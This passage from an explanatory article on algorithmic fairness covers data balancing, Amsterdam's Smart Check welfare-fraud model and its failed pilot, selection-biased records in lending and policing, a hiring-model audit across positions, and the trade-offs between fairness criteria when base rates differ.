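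Their measure is a poor choice for hiring. If an employer hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women, the data count as biased under this measure because the four combinations of gender and outcome differ in size, although both groups have the same base rate of 25%. Tokas and colleagues recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for such cases. But that measure showed no amplification on their balanced image data, so a developer can't rely on it to find hidden factors. Comparing error rates between groups is a simpler check.

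### Removing group information during training

Wang and colleagues propose changing the training method instead of the data. One network learns to predict the labels, while a second learns to predict gender from the first network's internal representation, the numbers it calculates from each picture. Training penalises the first network whenever the second predicts gender correctly.

For activities, this reduced the excess leakage from 20.5 to 6.6 points without any balancing. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, fell from 40.1 to 37.9. Balancing alone did not reduce the excess, and it lowered the F1 score to 33.9, partly because it discarded about 40% of the pictures. Combining the two reduced the excess to 4.6 points and the F1 score to 30.4.

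Jones and Glocker (2025) prove in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that if the data in use resemble the training data, removing group information from a representation can't be effective without some loss of accuracy. An ordinary model would encode that information only if it helped to predict the label, so removing it discards something useful. The method can help only if the link between group and label is expected to weaken or disappear in use.

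### Finding out which case applies

The records alone can't identify the right causal graph. Jones and Glocker point out that, for any training data, one can construct opposing causal models that fit equally well. They give three medical examples that would look much alike in a table of base rates:

- Hospitals in different places scan patients at different stages of a disease, so the same diagnosis looks different in each group.
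- Unequal access to health care makes the disease itself more common in one group.
- A language model reads diagnoses from doctors' reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another.

Joint balancing suits the second example best, if the disease looks the same in both groups and the aim is equal error rates. In the first example, people with the same label have different features depending on their group, so a gap remains after balancing. In the third, the balancing weights are calculated from wrong labels. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the hospitals work.

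A developer can, however, measure whether the features differ between people with the same label. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) used such a measure in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* to study a simpler kind of balancing, which changes each group's share of the training data. They varied the share from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of records fixed. For some groups, such as older patients in a set of chest X-rays, accuracy hardly depended on the share. Accuracy on one source of skin images was almost 10% lower when the training data included no images from that source.

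The model tended to represent the sensitive groups differently from the rest. Alloula and colleagues measured this difference among people with the same label, using the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any event, so it is 0 if the model represents the groups identically and 1 if their representations don't overlap at all. When they adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect on accuracy within the groups. Balancing by the type or angle of the scan, which the models represented more distinctly, raised accuracy within the groups by about three percentage points.

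The experiments didn't measure selection rates, but the same distance limits the selection gap in jointly balanced data. If the distance is at most 0.05 for each label, no decision based on that representation can favour one group by more than five percentage points in such data. A large distance doesn't prove that a gap exists, because the model may not use the part of the representation in which the groups differ. Estimates of the distance also tend to be too high when samples are small. One group in the skin images had only 60 pictures, so few that a developer could easily mistake noise for a real difference.

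## Why does a gap closed in testing return in use?

Developers usually confirm that they have closed the gap by testing the model on records held back from the training data. In use, the model makes predictions about different people at a later date, including people whom the old process would never have recorded. In Amsterdam, a correction that had worked in testing reversed within months. In some American hiring models, parity held on average across all jobs but failed in many of them.

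### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so not being flagged is the favourable outcome. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Their *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing personal records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

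The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not receive gender, nationality or age, and the city also left out postcodes because they could act as proxies.

More than half of the training records had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers in the old process flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The city had therefore trained the model on people already under suspicion, but would use it on everyone who applied. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on investigators' subjective judgement.

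The first model flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones:

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The selection rates were 65.4% and 47.0%, a gap of 18.5 points and an impact ratio of 0.72. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones had the "investigation worthy" label. If the model's error rates had been the same for both groups, this 13-point difference in base rates would have produced a gap of only about two points. Most of the gap arose because the model selected Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with the same label at different rates.

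Each row of the table uses a different standard of fairness. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last standard, because a larger share of their flags were wrong. The city chose the standard in the second row because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on each group. It therefore tried to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, rather than selection rates.

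To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that the caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

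The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality who had needed investigating and to people with a non-Western nationality who had not, and less weight to everyone else. Kamiran and Calders's weights follow the same pattern when one group has more unfavourable labels, but they are not guaranteed to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged. Ionescu and colleagues write that reweighting may be effective when selection rates ought to be equal and there is evidence that bias has raised one group's rate and lowered the other's, but Amsterdam was not trying to equalise selection rates.

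In testing, the reweighting worked, and the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

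The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often flags were wrong widened, and the model became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

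### What happened in the pilot

In 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot of a few months. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying applications that needed investigation. The biases had also reversed. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. In November, the city official in charge of social affairs ended the project. The city returned to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that their mistakes also affected women and Dutch nationals more.

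Smart Check flagged too many people because its scores reflected training data in which more than half of the people needed investigating. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Suppose that 50% of people in the training data and 7% of new applicants truly needed investigating. A new applicant who scored 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of needing an investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

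The auditors could not explain why the biases reversed, and Lighthouse Reports says it is hard to tell what caused the fall in performance. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. When it reran the reweighted model, the results differed slightly from those in its bias report but led to the same conclusions.

Part of the reversal could be chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, also 22% more, a difference at least that large would arise only about one time in 30. Investigators may also have applied the "investigation worthy" label differently in the pilot, which would change the number of wrong flags even if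 the model behaved as before.

### When base rates change

A model can lose parity in use even if its error rates are the same as in testing. A group's selection rate also depends on its base rate, as the identity in the lending example shows. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers the case where base rates change but the distribution of features among people with the same group and label does not. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalised odds in testing still does in use, but selection rates that were equal in testing generally don't stay equal.

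Take the lender that approved 38 people in each group by refusing 18 of the 56 in A who had the yes/no feature. If a factory closure cuts B's base rate from 30% to 20%, the same model approves only 32 people in B but still 38 in A. For the selection rates to stay equal, A's base rate would have to fall by about 15 points at the same time. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is true of any useful model with fixed cut-offs. If it has equal selection rates both before and after a change in base rates, then

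change in A's base rate × (TPR − FPR in A) = change in B's base rate × (TPR − FPR in B).

Real changes will rarely match this closely.

Amsterdam's chosen measure can also shift after testing, because the share of a group that a model wrongly flags depends on how many of its members don't need investigating. If reweighting had brought that share to 15% for both Dutch and non-Dutch people in the data behind the table, the model would have wrongly flagged 28% of the Dutch people who didn't need investigating and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. If 93% of new applicants in both groups didn't need investigating, a model with the same error rates would wrongly flag 26% of all Dutch applicants and 35% of all non-Dutch ones. The bias would have returned in its original direction, against non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot it reversed, so on these assumptions a change in base rates can't be the whole explanation.

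A developer can detect such a change without waiting for new labels. Rearranging the identity gives

base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the lender sees its selection rate in B fall to 32%, it can calculate that B's base rate is now (0.32 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 20%. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to correct the model's scores and choose new cut-offs for each group. This can restore equal selection rates, but it adjusts the finished model instead of the training data, and separate cut-offs raise the legal problems described earlier.

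*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes training a model so that its fairness guarantees hold for any mix of groups it is used on, which means a developer doesn't need to know the mix in advance. In Amsterdam, though, the mix of people within each group probably changed too, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate partly by how their applications looked.

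### When earlier decisions choose the records

Lenders and police forces face the same problem as Amsterdam, because they have outcomes only for people they chose to approve or search. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that correcting a model on such records can leave it biased against the group that the earlier decisions disadvantaged.

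In the earlier credit example, good repayers earn each rating at the same rate in both groups. Suppose the lender's staff used to approve everyone with a high rating in either group, but approved everyone with a middling rating in A and only a third of those in B.

| Good repayers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 36 high, 18 middling, 6 low | 18 high, 9 middling, 3 low |
| In the lender's records | 36 high, 18 middling | 18 high, 3 middling |
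| Share with a high rating, all applicants | 60% | 60% |
| Share with a high rating, records | 67% | 86% |

A new model that approves only people with high ratings would have a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, meaning that it would approve 60% of the good repayers in each. But in the lender's records, the rate appears to be 67% in A and 86% in B, so the model seems to favour B. To equalise the recorded rates, a developer would have to refuse some of B's applicants with high ratings, until the model approved only 14 of B's 21 recorded good repayers. Its true positive rate among all applicants in B would then be 14 out of 30, or 47%. The correction would create a gap of 13 points against B, the group that the staff had already treated more harshly.

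Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The staff approved less promising applicants in A than in B, so the good repayers in B's records are unusually strong compared with B's good repayers overall. Kallus and Zhou prove that if this difference is large enough over a range of cut-offs, equalising true positive rates on the records will disadvantage the group that got less benefit of the doubt. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants from two groups, the correction based on past loans always set a higher cut-off for the disadvantaged group than a correction based on all applicants would have.

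Their real example was "stop, question and frisk", the New York police's practice of stopping pedestrians on suspicion and sometimes searching them. They trained a model on records of stops for suspected weapon possession to predict who was innocent, meaning that a search would find no weapon. They then made two corrected versions. The first satisfied equal opportunity, so it wrongly targeted the same share of innocent people in every group. The second satisfied equalised odds, so it also missed the same share of people carrying weapons in every group. Both conditions held in the police records. The table compares those results with estimates for the city's population.

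| | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalised odds | Weapon carriers missed, equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police records, every group | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| City, White | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| City, Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| City, White Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| City, other | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Under the first version, an innocent White Hispanic person was almost twice as likely to be a target as an innocent White person. The second version narrowed the differences among innocent people, but it missed White weapon carriers more often than those in any other group.

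The city figures are estimates, since nobody knows what the police would have found if they had searched the people they never stopped. Kallus and Zhou weighted the records to match the city's mix of race and police precinct, and assumed that the people stopped were otherwise like others of the same race in the same precinct. This is a strong assumption, because the features included officers' reasons for suspicion, and most residents had given officers no reason to suspect them. The results are good evidence that parity depends on whom the records cover, but the exact percentages are less certain.

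The same kind of weighting can improve the correction itself. Each person counts in inverse proportion to the chance that someone like them would be in the records. The lender recorded only a third of B's good repayers with middling ratings, so each of the three it recorded would count three times. People with high ratings would then make up 67% of the weighted good repayers in both groups, and the developer would see that the new model needed no correction. Unlike Kamiran and Calders's weights, these make the records resemble the people the model will be used on.

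These weights can still leave a gap. Calculating them requires the features of everyone in the target population, including people without outcomes, and they are correct only if those features explain who got into the records. If staff also relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews, the weights will be wrong. Weighting also can't correct for people who had no chance of getting into the records. Nobody with a low rating ever got a loan, so the lender could not find out whether low ratings were more common among B's good repayers than among A's.

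This argument may help to explain Amsterdam's reversal. Caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the reweighted model was biased against those same groups. If caseworkers investigated these groups on weaker grounds, the records of past investigations would include many women and Dutch nationals who didn't look suspicious, but only the men and foreign nationals who looked most suspicious. A model that appeared fair on those records would then be biased against women and Dutch nationals among ordinary applicants. But the published totals can't confirm this, and the city equalised a different measure from the one in Kallus and Zhou's proof.

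### Parity on average in hiring

It is hard to know how typical Amsterdam is. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that there have been comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. The largest body of evidence comes from private hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Models built by pymetrics screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022.

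Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 50%, and employers were likely to reject the others without a human considering them.

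Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In a study it funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. It had not edited the data, so the case doesn't test reweighting or relabelling. But a constraint acts on a model's decisions more directly than a change to the data does, so if parity imposed by a constraint doesn't carry over to real applicants, there is little reason to expect parity from edited data to do so.

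The models easily pass the four-fifths rule when all positions are pooled. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, and counted a breach of the rule as adverse impact only if it was statistically significant.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Impact ratio, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
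| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Some of several hundred tests will fail by chance, so the last column applies a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5%. About 82 positions still showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and only about four of those are likely to be false alarms.

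These positions received 39,986 applications from Black people, 26% of all the applications Black people made. If Black applicants had been recommended as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have succeeded, so the average shortfall was about 29 percentage points. Spread over all Black people's applications, the shortfall is only about seven points, which is small enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

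Differences can also cancel out when results for different jobs are combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of the study, gives the example of a hypothetical model that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each kind of job. If the model recommends 80 Black and 60 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 White applicants for finance jobs, it selects 55% of each group overall. In the real data, even combining positions by occupation hid the problem in every category except architecture and engineering.

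Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, so they can't say whether the models for these positions met the company's standard before release. If the models did meet it, there are two likely reasons why parity didn't last. One is that people who apply for a particular job differ from the employees and database profiles used in training. For instance, a recruitment drive at different universities could change the mix of Black applicants but not of White applicants.

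The other reason is that small samples can make unequal models look equal. Suppose a model would select 60% of one group and 45% of another, an impact ratio of 0.75. In a test on 50 people from each group, the ratio would reach 0.8 more than a third of the time, compared with about 7% of the time in a test on 1,000 from each group. A vendor that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a small test tends to end up with a version that passed by luck.

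The true number of affected positions may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race, so many positions had too little data to test. But the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They can show that selection rates differed, but not whether the models were wrong about anyone or whether an employer broke the law.

Regulators can miss such differences too. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have hiring algorithms audited for bias. But the city's guidance lets vendors supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge the data before calculating impact ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, which matches how the federal guidelines define adverse impact. But this shrinks the samples, and fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for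 adverse impact on Black applicants. Combining positions that use the same model would give larger samples, but it could again hide differences between jobs that attract different applicants.

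## What do equal rates cost, and who bears the cost?

A lender that keeps its selection rates equal in both testing and use must still make some wrong decisions if the groups' base rates differ. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum number of errors. The common rate the lender chooses determines which group suffers from them.

### The smallest possible number of errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a model has the same selection rate in both groups, then

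error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates.

A group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. For instance, if 60 people would repay and the lender approves 45, at least 15 decisions are wrong. If two groups have base rates of 60% and 30% but the same selection rate, these differences add up to at least 30 percentage points, so the two error rates do too.

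Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A would repay a loan, but only 30 of 100 in group B. A lender that approved both groups at the same rate would make mistakes even if it knew exactly who would repay. If it approved 30 people in each group, it would refuse 30 good repayers in A and make no mistakes in B. If it approved 60 in each, it would make no mistakes in A and 30 bad loans in B. If it approved 45 in each, it would refuse 15 good repayers in A and make 15 bad loans in B. Whatever equal rate it chose, at least one group would have an error rate of 15% or more.

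The actual lender, which knows only the yes/no feature, is right about 160 of the 200 applicants. Suppose it now uses group membership to equalise approvals as accurately as it can:

| Approvals in each group | Correct decisions | Good repayers in A who lose loans | Extra defaults in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 147 | 15 | 0 |
| 47 | 146 | 8 | 8 |
| 56 | 145 | 0 | 16 |

Accuracy is almost the same in all three cases, but the burden moves from one group to the other. When the groups are the same size, approving 38% of each is most accurate, and the burden falls on A, because some of its good repayers are refused. If A made up more than about 53% of applicants, those refusals would cause more errors, and approving 56% of each group would be most accurate. The burden would then fall on B, because some of its members would get loans they can't repay.

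The bound is a minimum, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose under parity. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult income data, where the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Under parity, the error rates for men and women therefore had to add up to at least 19.7 points, but the ordinary network's added up to 27.5. The researchers then penalised the network for revealing sex, much as Wang and colleagues did with photographs. A moderate penalty cut the selection gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised the overall error rate only from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong cut the gap by another 0.4 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

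Each point of selection gap that a lender accepts lowers the bound by one point. The bound counts errors against the recorded labels. If the lender's staff had mislabelled half of B's good repayers, both groups' true base rates would be 60%, and parity would not force any errors against the true labels.

### Conditions that can't hold together

Other fairness conditions also conflict when base rates differ. The best-known dispute concerns Compas, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

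Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the unequal error rates were a direct consequence of the equal reliability. In records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White ones reoffended. Her formula links the base rate to the reliability of a prediction and its error rates. For the lender's approvals, it is

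FPR = base rate / (1 − base rate) × wrong share of approvals / correct share of approvals × TPR.

Suppose 86% of the applicants the lender approved in each group would repay, and the TPR was 80% in both. The FPR would then be 20% in A and 6% in B, so an applicant who would not repay would be more than three times as likely to get a loan in A as in B. For a useful model, the share of approvals that are correct, the TPR and the FPR can all be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the approvals are never wrong.

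Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People with a favourable label have the same average score in both groups.
- People with an unfavourable label have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features predict every label perfectly. Calibrated scores average out to the group's base rate, so if the good repayers' average falls short of 100%, the bad repayers' scores must make up the difference. In group A, which has 60 good repayers and 40 bad ones, each point of shortfall adds 1.5 points to the bad repayers' average. In B, with 30 and 70, it adds only 0.43 points. Both averages can therefore match across the groups only if there is no shortfall,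 which requires perfect prediction. Under the group-aware lender's calibrated scores, good repayers average 74% in A and 52% in B.

Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately weakens the conflict but doesn't remove it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The conflict can therefore be minor when the base rates are close. In the example above, raising B's base rate from 30% to 55% would shrink the difference in FPR from 14 points to 4. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other instead of exactly equal, which makes a solution easier to find and can improve accuracy.

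Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict. The identity in the lending example shows that both can hold only if the groups' base rates are equal or the model is no better than chance. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, therefore urge organisations to compare base rates before relying on parity. They note that many legal and professional frameworks use parity because it needs no reliable labels.

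### When a constraint makes the model more accurate

All of these costs are calculated on the assumption that the labels are right. If the labels are biased, a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate by stopping it from fitting their errors. *Recovering from Biased Data*, by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, shows when this happens.

In the model, the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, so the true base rates are equal. The records of group A are accurate. In group B, some records are missing, some people whose true label is favourable have been given an unfavourable one, or both. These faults occur at random among people in B with the same true label.

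For example, suppose that 50 of the 100 applicants in each group have a steady job. 40 of those 50 would repay, and so would 10 of the 50 without one. The best rule is to approve everyone with a steady job, which is right for 80% of people in each group. Now suppose that staff mislabel half of B's good repayers. Only 20 of the 50 people in B with a steady job still have a favourable label, which is fewer than half, so a group-aware model learns to refuse everyone in B. Judged by the records, refusing everyone makes 25 errors in B and the best rule makes 35. Judged by who would actually repay, refusing everyone makes 50 errors and the best rule makes 20.

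Equal opportunity prevents this mistake. If the model refused everyone in B, its true positive rate there would be zero, so it would have to refuse everyone in A as well. That would add 30 errors in A, more than the 10 it appears to save in B.

A constraint can help only if the best rule still satisfies it when measured on the faulty records. The table shows the rates that rule appears to have in group B. Its rates in group A are those in the first row.

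| Records of group B | Selection rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Half of good repayers mislabelled | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Half of good repayers missing | 40% | 80% | 20% |

Only the TPR is unchanged in every row, so only equal opportunity permits the best rule in all three cases. Equalised odds excludes it when labels are wrong, and demographic parity excludes it when records are missing. Blum and Stangl write that parity also fails when labels are wrong, but their counterexample involves missing records. Mislabelling alone doesn't change how many people have a steady job, so in this example parity would recover the best rule.

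The equal opportunity constraint is guaranteed to recover the best rule if B makes up no more than a third of the population and that rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time. This holds however many of B's good repayers are mislabelled or missing, as long as some correctly labelled ones remain. The theorem also assumes unlimited data.

Reweighting B's favourable labels works when the data has only wrong labels or only missing records, but it can fail when the data has both. Suppose a quarter of each group would repay, and the features identify them perfectly. Of 200 people in B, 50 would repay, but staff mislabel 25 of them and lose the records of 100 of the 150 bad repayers. The remaining 100 records have 25 favourable labels, the same share as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet half of B's good repayers are labelled as bad ones, and with slightly more mislabelling the model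 would refuse all of B's good repayers.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result on equal opportunity to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate model of the chosen type is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. The mislabelling must still follow the assumed pattern. If staff were harsher on applicants in B without a steady job, the recorded true positive rate would change, and equal opportunity could exclude the best rule.

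Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the idea in *Unlocking Fairness*. They used artificial data and the Compas records, treating the recorded Compas outcomes as true. They added errors to the labels that depended on group membership, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them against both the altered and the true labels. The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate than an ordinary model when tested against the altered labels, but they were more accurate against the true ones, and their advantage grew as the altered labels got worse.

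For this test, the researchers selected Compas records so that both groups had the same true base rate. When they kept the original difference, enforcing parity reduced true accuracy until the label errors were severe enough, and then improved it. Parity can therefore help even if the groups' true base rates differ, but a developer would need to know that the labels distort the difference more than parity does.

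In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues also made favourable labels artificially rare among the disadvantaged group's training records. Reweighting and a parity penalty based on those records both overcorrected, so the models selected the other group too rarely. A penalty based on a large set of unlabelled people, who had not gone through the same selection, kept the rates nearly equal and improved accuracy. For a lender, this would mean measuring parity among all applicants instead of past borrowers. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and concludes that reweighting corrects selection bias but not label bias.

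Few real data sets have both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, used one on school performance. Models trained on the biased labels became more accurate on the unbiased ones as they became fairer. The methods that seemed to lose the least accuracy when tested on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who tests only on biased labels, as is usual, may pick the wrong method. This is better evidence than a simulation, though it comes from a single data set.

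### What happens to borrowers afterwards

A loan is a favourable outcome only if the borrower can repay it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what happens to people's credit scores after the lender's decision. Repaying raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, so

expected change in score = chance of repaying × gain + chance of default × loss,

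where the loss is a negative number. Refusal leaves the score unchanged.

Suppose repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 50. Under the lender's original policy, 24 of the 38 borrowers in B repay and 14 default, which raises the average score of the 100 people in B by 5 points. If the lender instead approves 47 people in each group, B's average rises by only 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, because B gains less than before. If the lender approves 56 in each group, B's average falls by 2.3 points, because nearly all the additional borrowers default. They call this active harm. As explained above, a lender that cares only about accuracy would choose the 56% rate if A were somewhat larger than B.

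Parity helps B if the lender is more cautious than is best for borrowers. Suppose a default costs the lender twice as much as a repaid loan earns. The lender then lends only to people with at least a 67% chance of repaying, although borrowers with more than a 50% chance gain on average. As with the 70% cut-off described earlier, it approves 56 people in A and nobody in B. Under parity, its most profitable policy is to approve 38 people in each group. B's average score then rises by 5 points instead of staying the same, while A's average gain falls from 20 points to about 14.

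Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some cases equal selection rates lower the score when equal true positive rates would not. A lender under neither constraint never lowers a group's average score if its standard is at least as strict as the borrowers' break-even point. When the lender underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, the constraints cause harm in fewer cases. Their experiments with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

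These results cover a single round of lending and don't count the lasting effects of being refused. Parity can look better over longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite Hu and Chen's labour-market work, in which temporary parity leads to a fair long-term equilibrium. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated decisions using 301,526 credit scores. Parity harmed the advantaged group at first, but both groups were eventually better off. Such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how people respond, and the longer the period, the more other economic changes can outweigh the lender's decisions.

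The lender may benefit as well. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares policies after borrowers' scores have changed. It shows that a lender can do better by approving slightly more of the disadvantaged group than is profitable today, if those who repay become good enough customers later. When the policy also approves fewer people in the advantaged group, the lender benefits only if it gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged one.

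However, a lender that measures success by accuracy can also appear to gain when borrowers default. Defaulting lowers their credit scores, which makes them easier to classify as bad risks, so more of the lender's later refusals are correct. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that an improvement for the lender does not prove that borrowers are better off.

### Should rates be equal when the labels are right?

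Some people defend parity even when every label is correct, because decisions based on accurate records can perpetuate the injustice that shaped those records. Wu and colleagues begin their paper with President Lyndon Johnson's comparison to a runner who has spent years in chains. Removing the chains and bringing him to the starting line doesn't make the race fair, even if the stopwatch is accurate. On this view, the errors that Zhao and Gordon count are worth accepting for access to education or work. The errors may also be temporary, if access changes the base rates.

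The case for equal rates is strongest for opportunities that an institution gives out partly to change who has them. Chouldechova writes that parity suits employment and admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but is difficult to justify for predicting reoffending. A university can reasonably aim for a diverse class as well as high grades. A hospital that diagnosed cancer at the same rate in two groups, despite different rates of cancer, would miss cases in one group or treat healthy people in the other. Ionescu and colleagues found missed cases of this kind in their simulations of reweighting, described earlier.

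Opponents object that parity rules out even a perfect model. Zhao and Gordon credit this point to Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in 2016 as alternatives that allow accurate predictions. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where equal rates for men and women would make the model too inaccurate to be useful. The lender already meets equal opportunity, so under that standard it could keep its 18-point gap. But equal opportunity relies on the labels, so it doesn't address the concern of someone who thinks good repayers are rare in B because of past injustice.

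A second objection is that equal approval rates can hold individuals to different standards depending on their group. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, Sam Corbett-Davies and his coauthors showed in 2017 that a decision-maker minimises its own costs by applying a single standard to everyone. For the lender, this means approving anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds its break-even point, whatever their group. Parity at 38 approvals per group breaks this rule, because the lender refuses 18 people in A with an 86% chance of repaying and approves 38 in B with a 63% chance. Wu and colleagues discuss this criticism as "latent affirmative action". They accept that different thresholds may serve legitimate policy goals, but regard the choice as political because statistics alone can't settle it.

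Defenders of parity can reply that a single standard isn't neutral either, if one group had less chance to meet it. This is a good reason to help group B, but not always by lending to more of its members. When most of the extra borrowers would default, parity harms some of the people it is supposed to compensate, and cheaper credit or help with existing debts would serve them better. The argument for parity is much stronger for jobs or university places, if most of the extra people selected could do well in them.

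Yeom and Tschantz recommend investigating when a model fails a fairness test, because automatically closing the gap leaves its cause in place. The lender might find wrong labels, a feature that works badly for one group, or a real difference in people's finances. If the difference in finances is real, and only then, the lender has to decide whether equal rates are worth making fewer correct decisions. The people who would lose loans or take on debts they can't repay have a claim to be heard in that decision.

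## Do the same limits hold for large language and image-text models?

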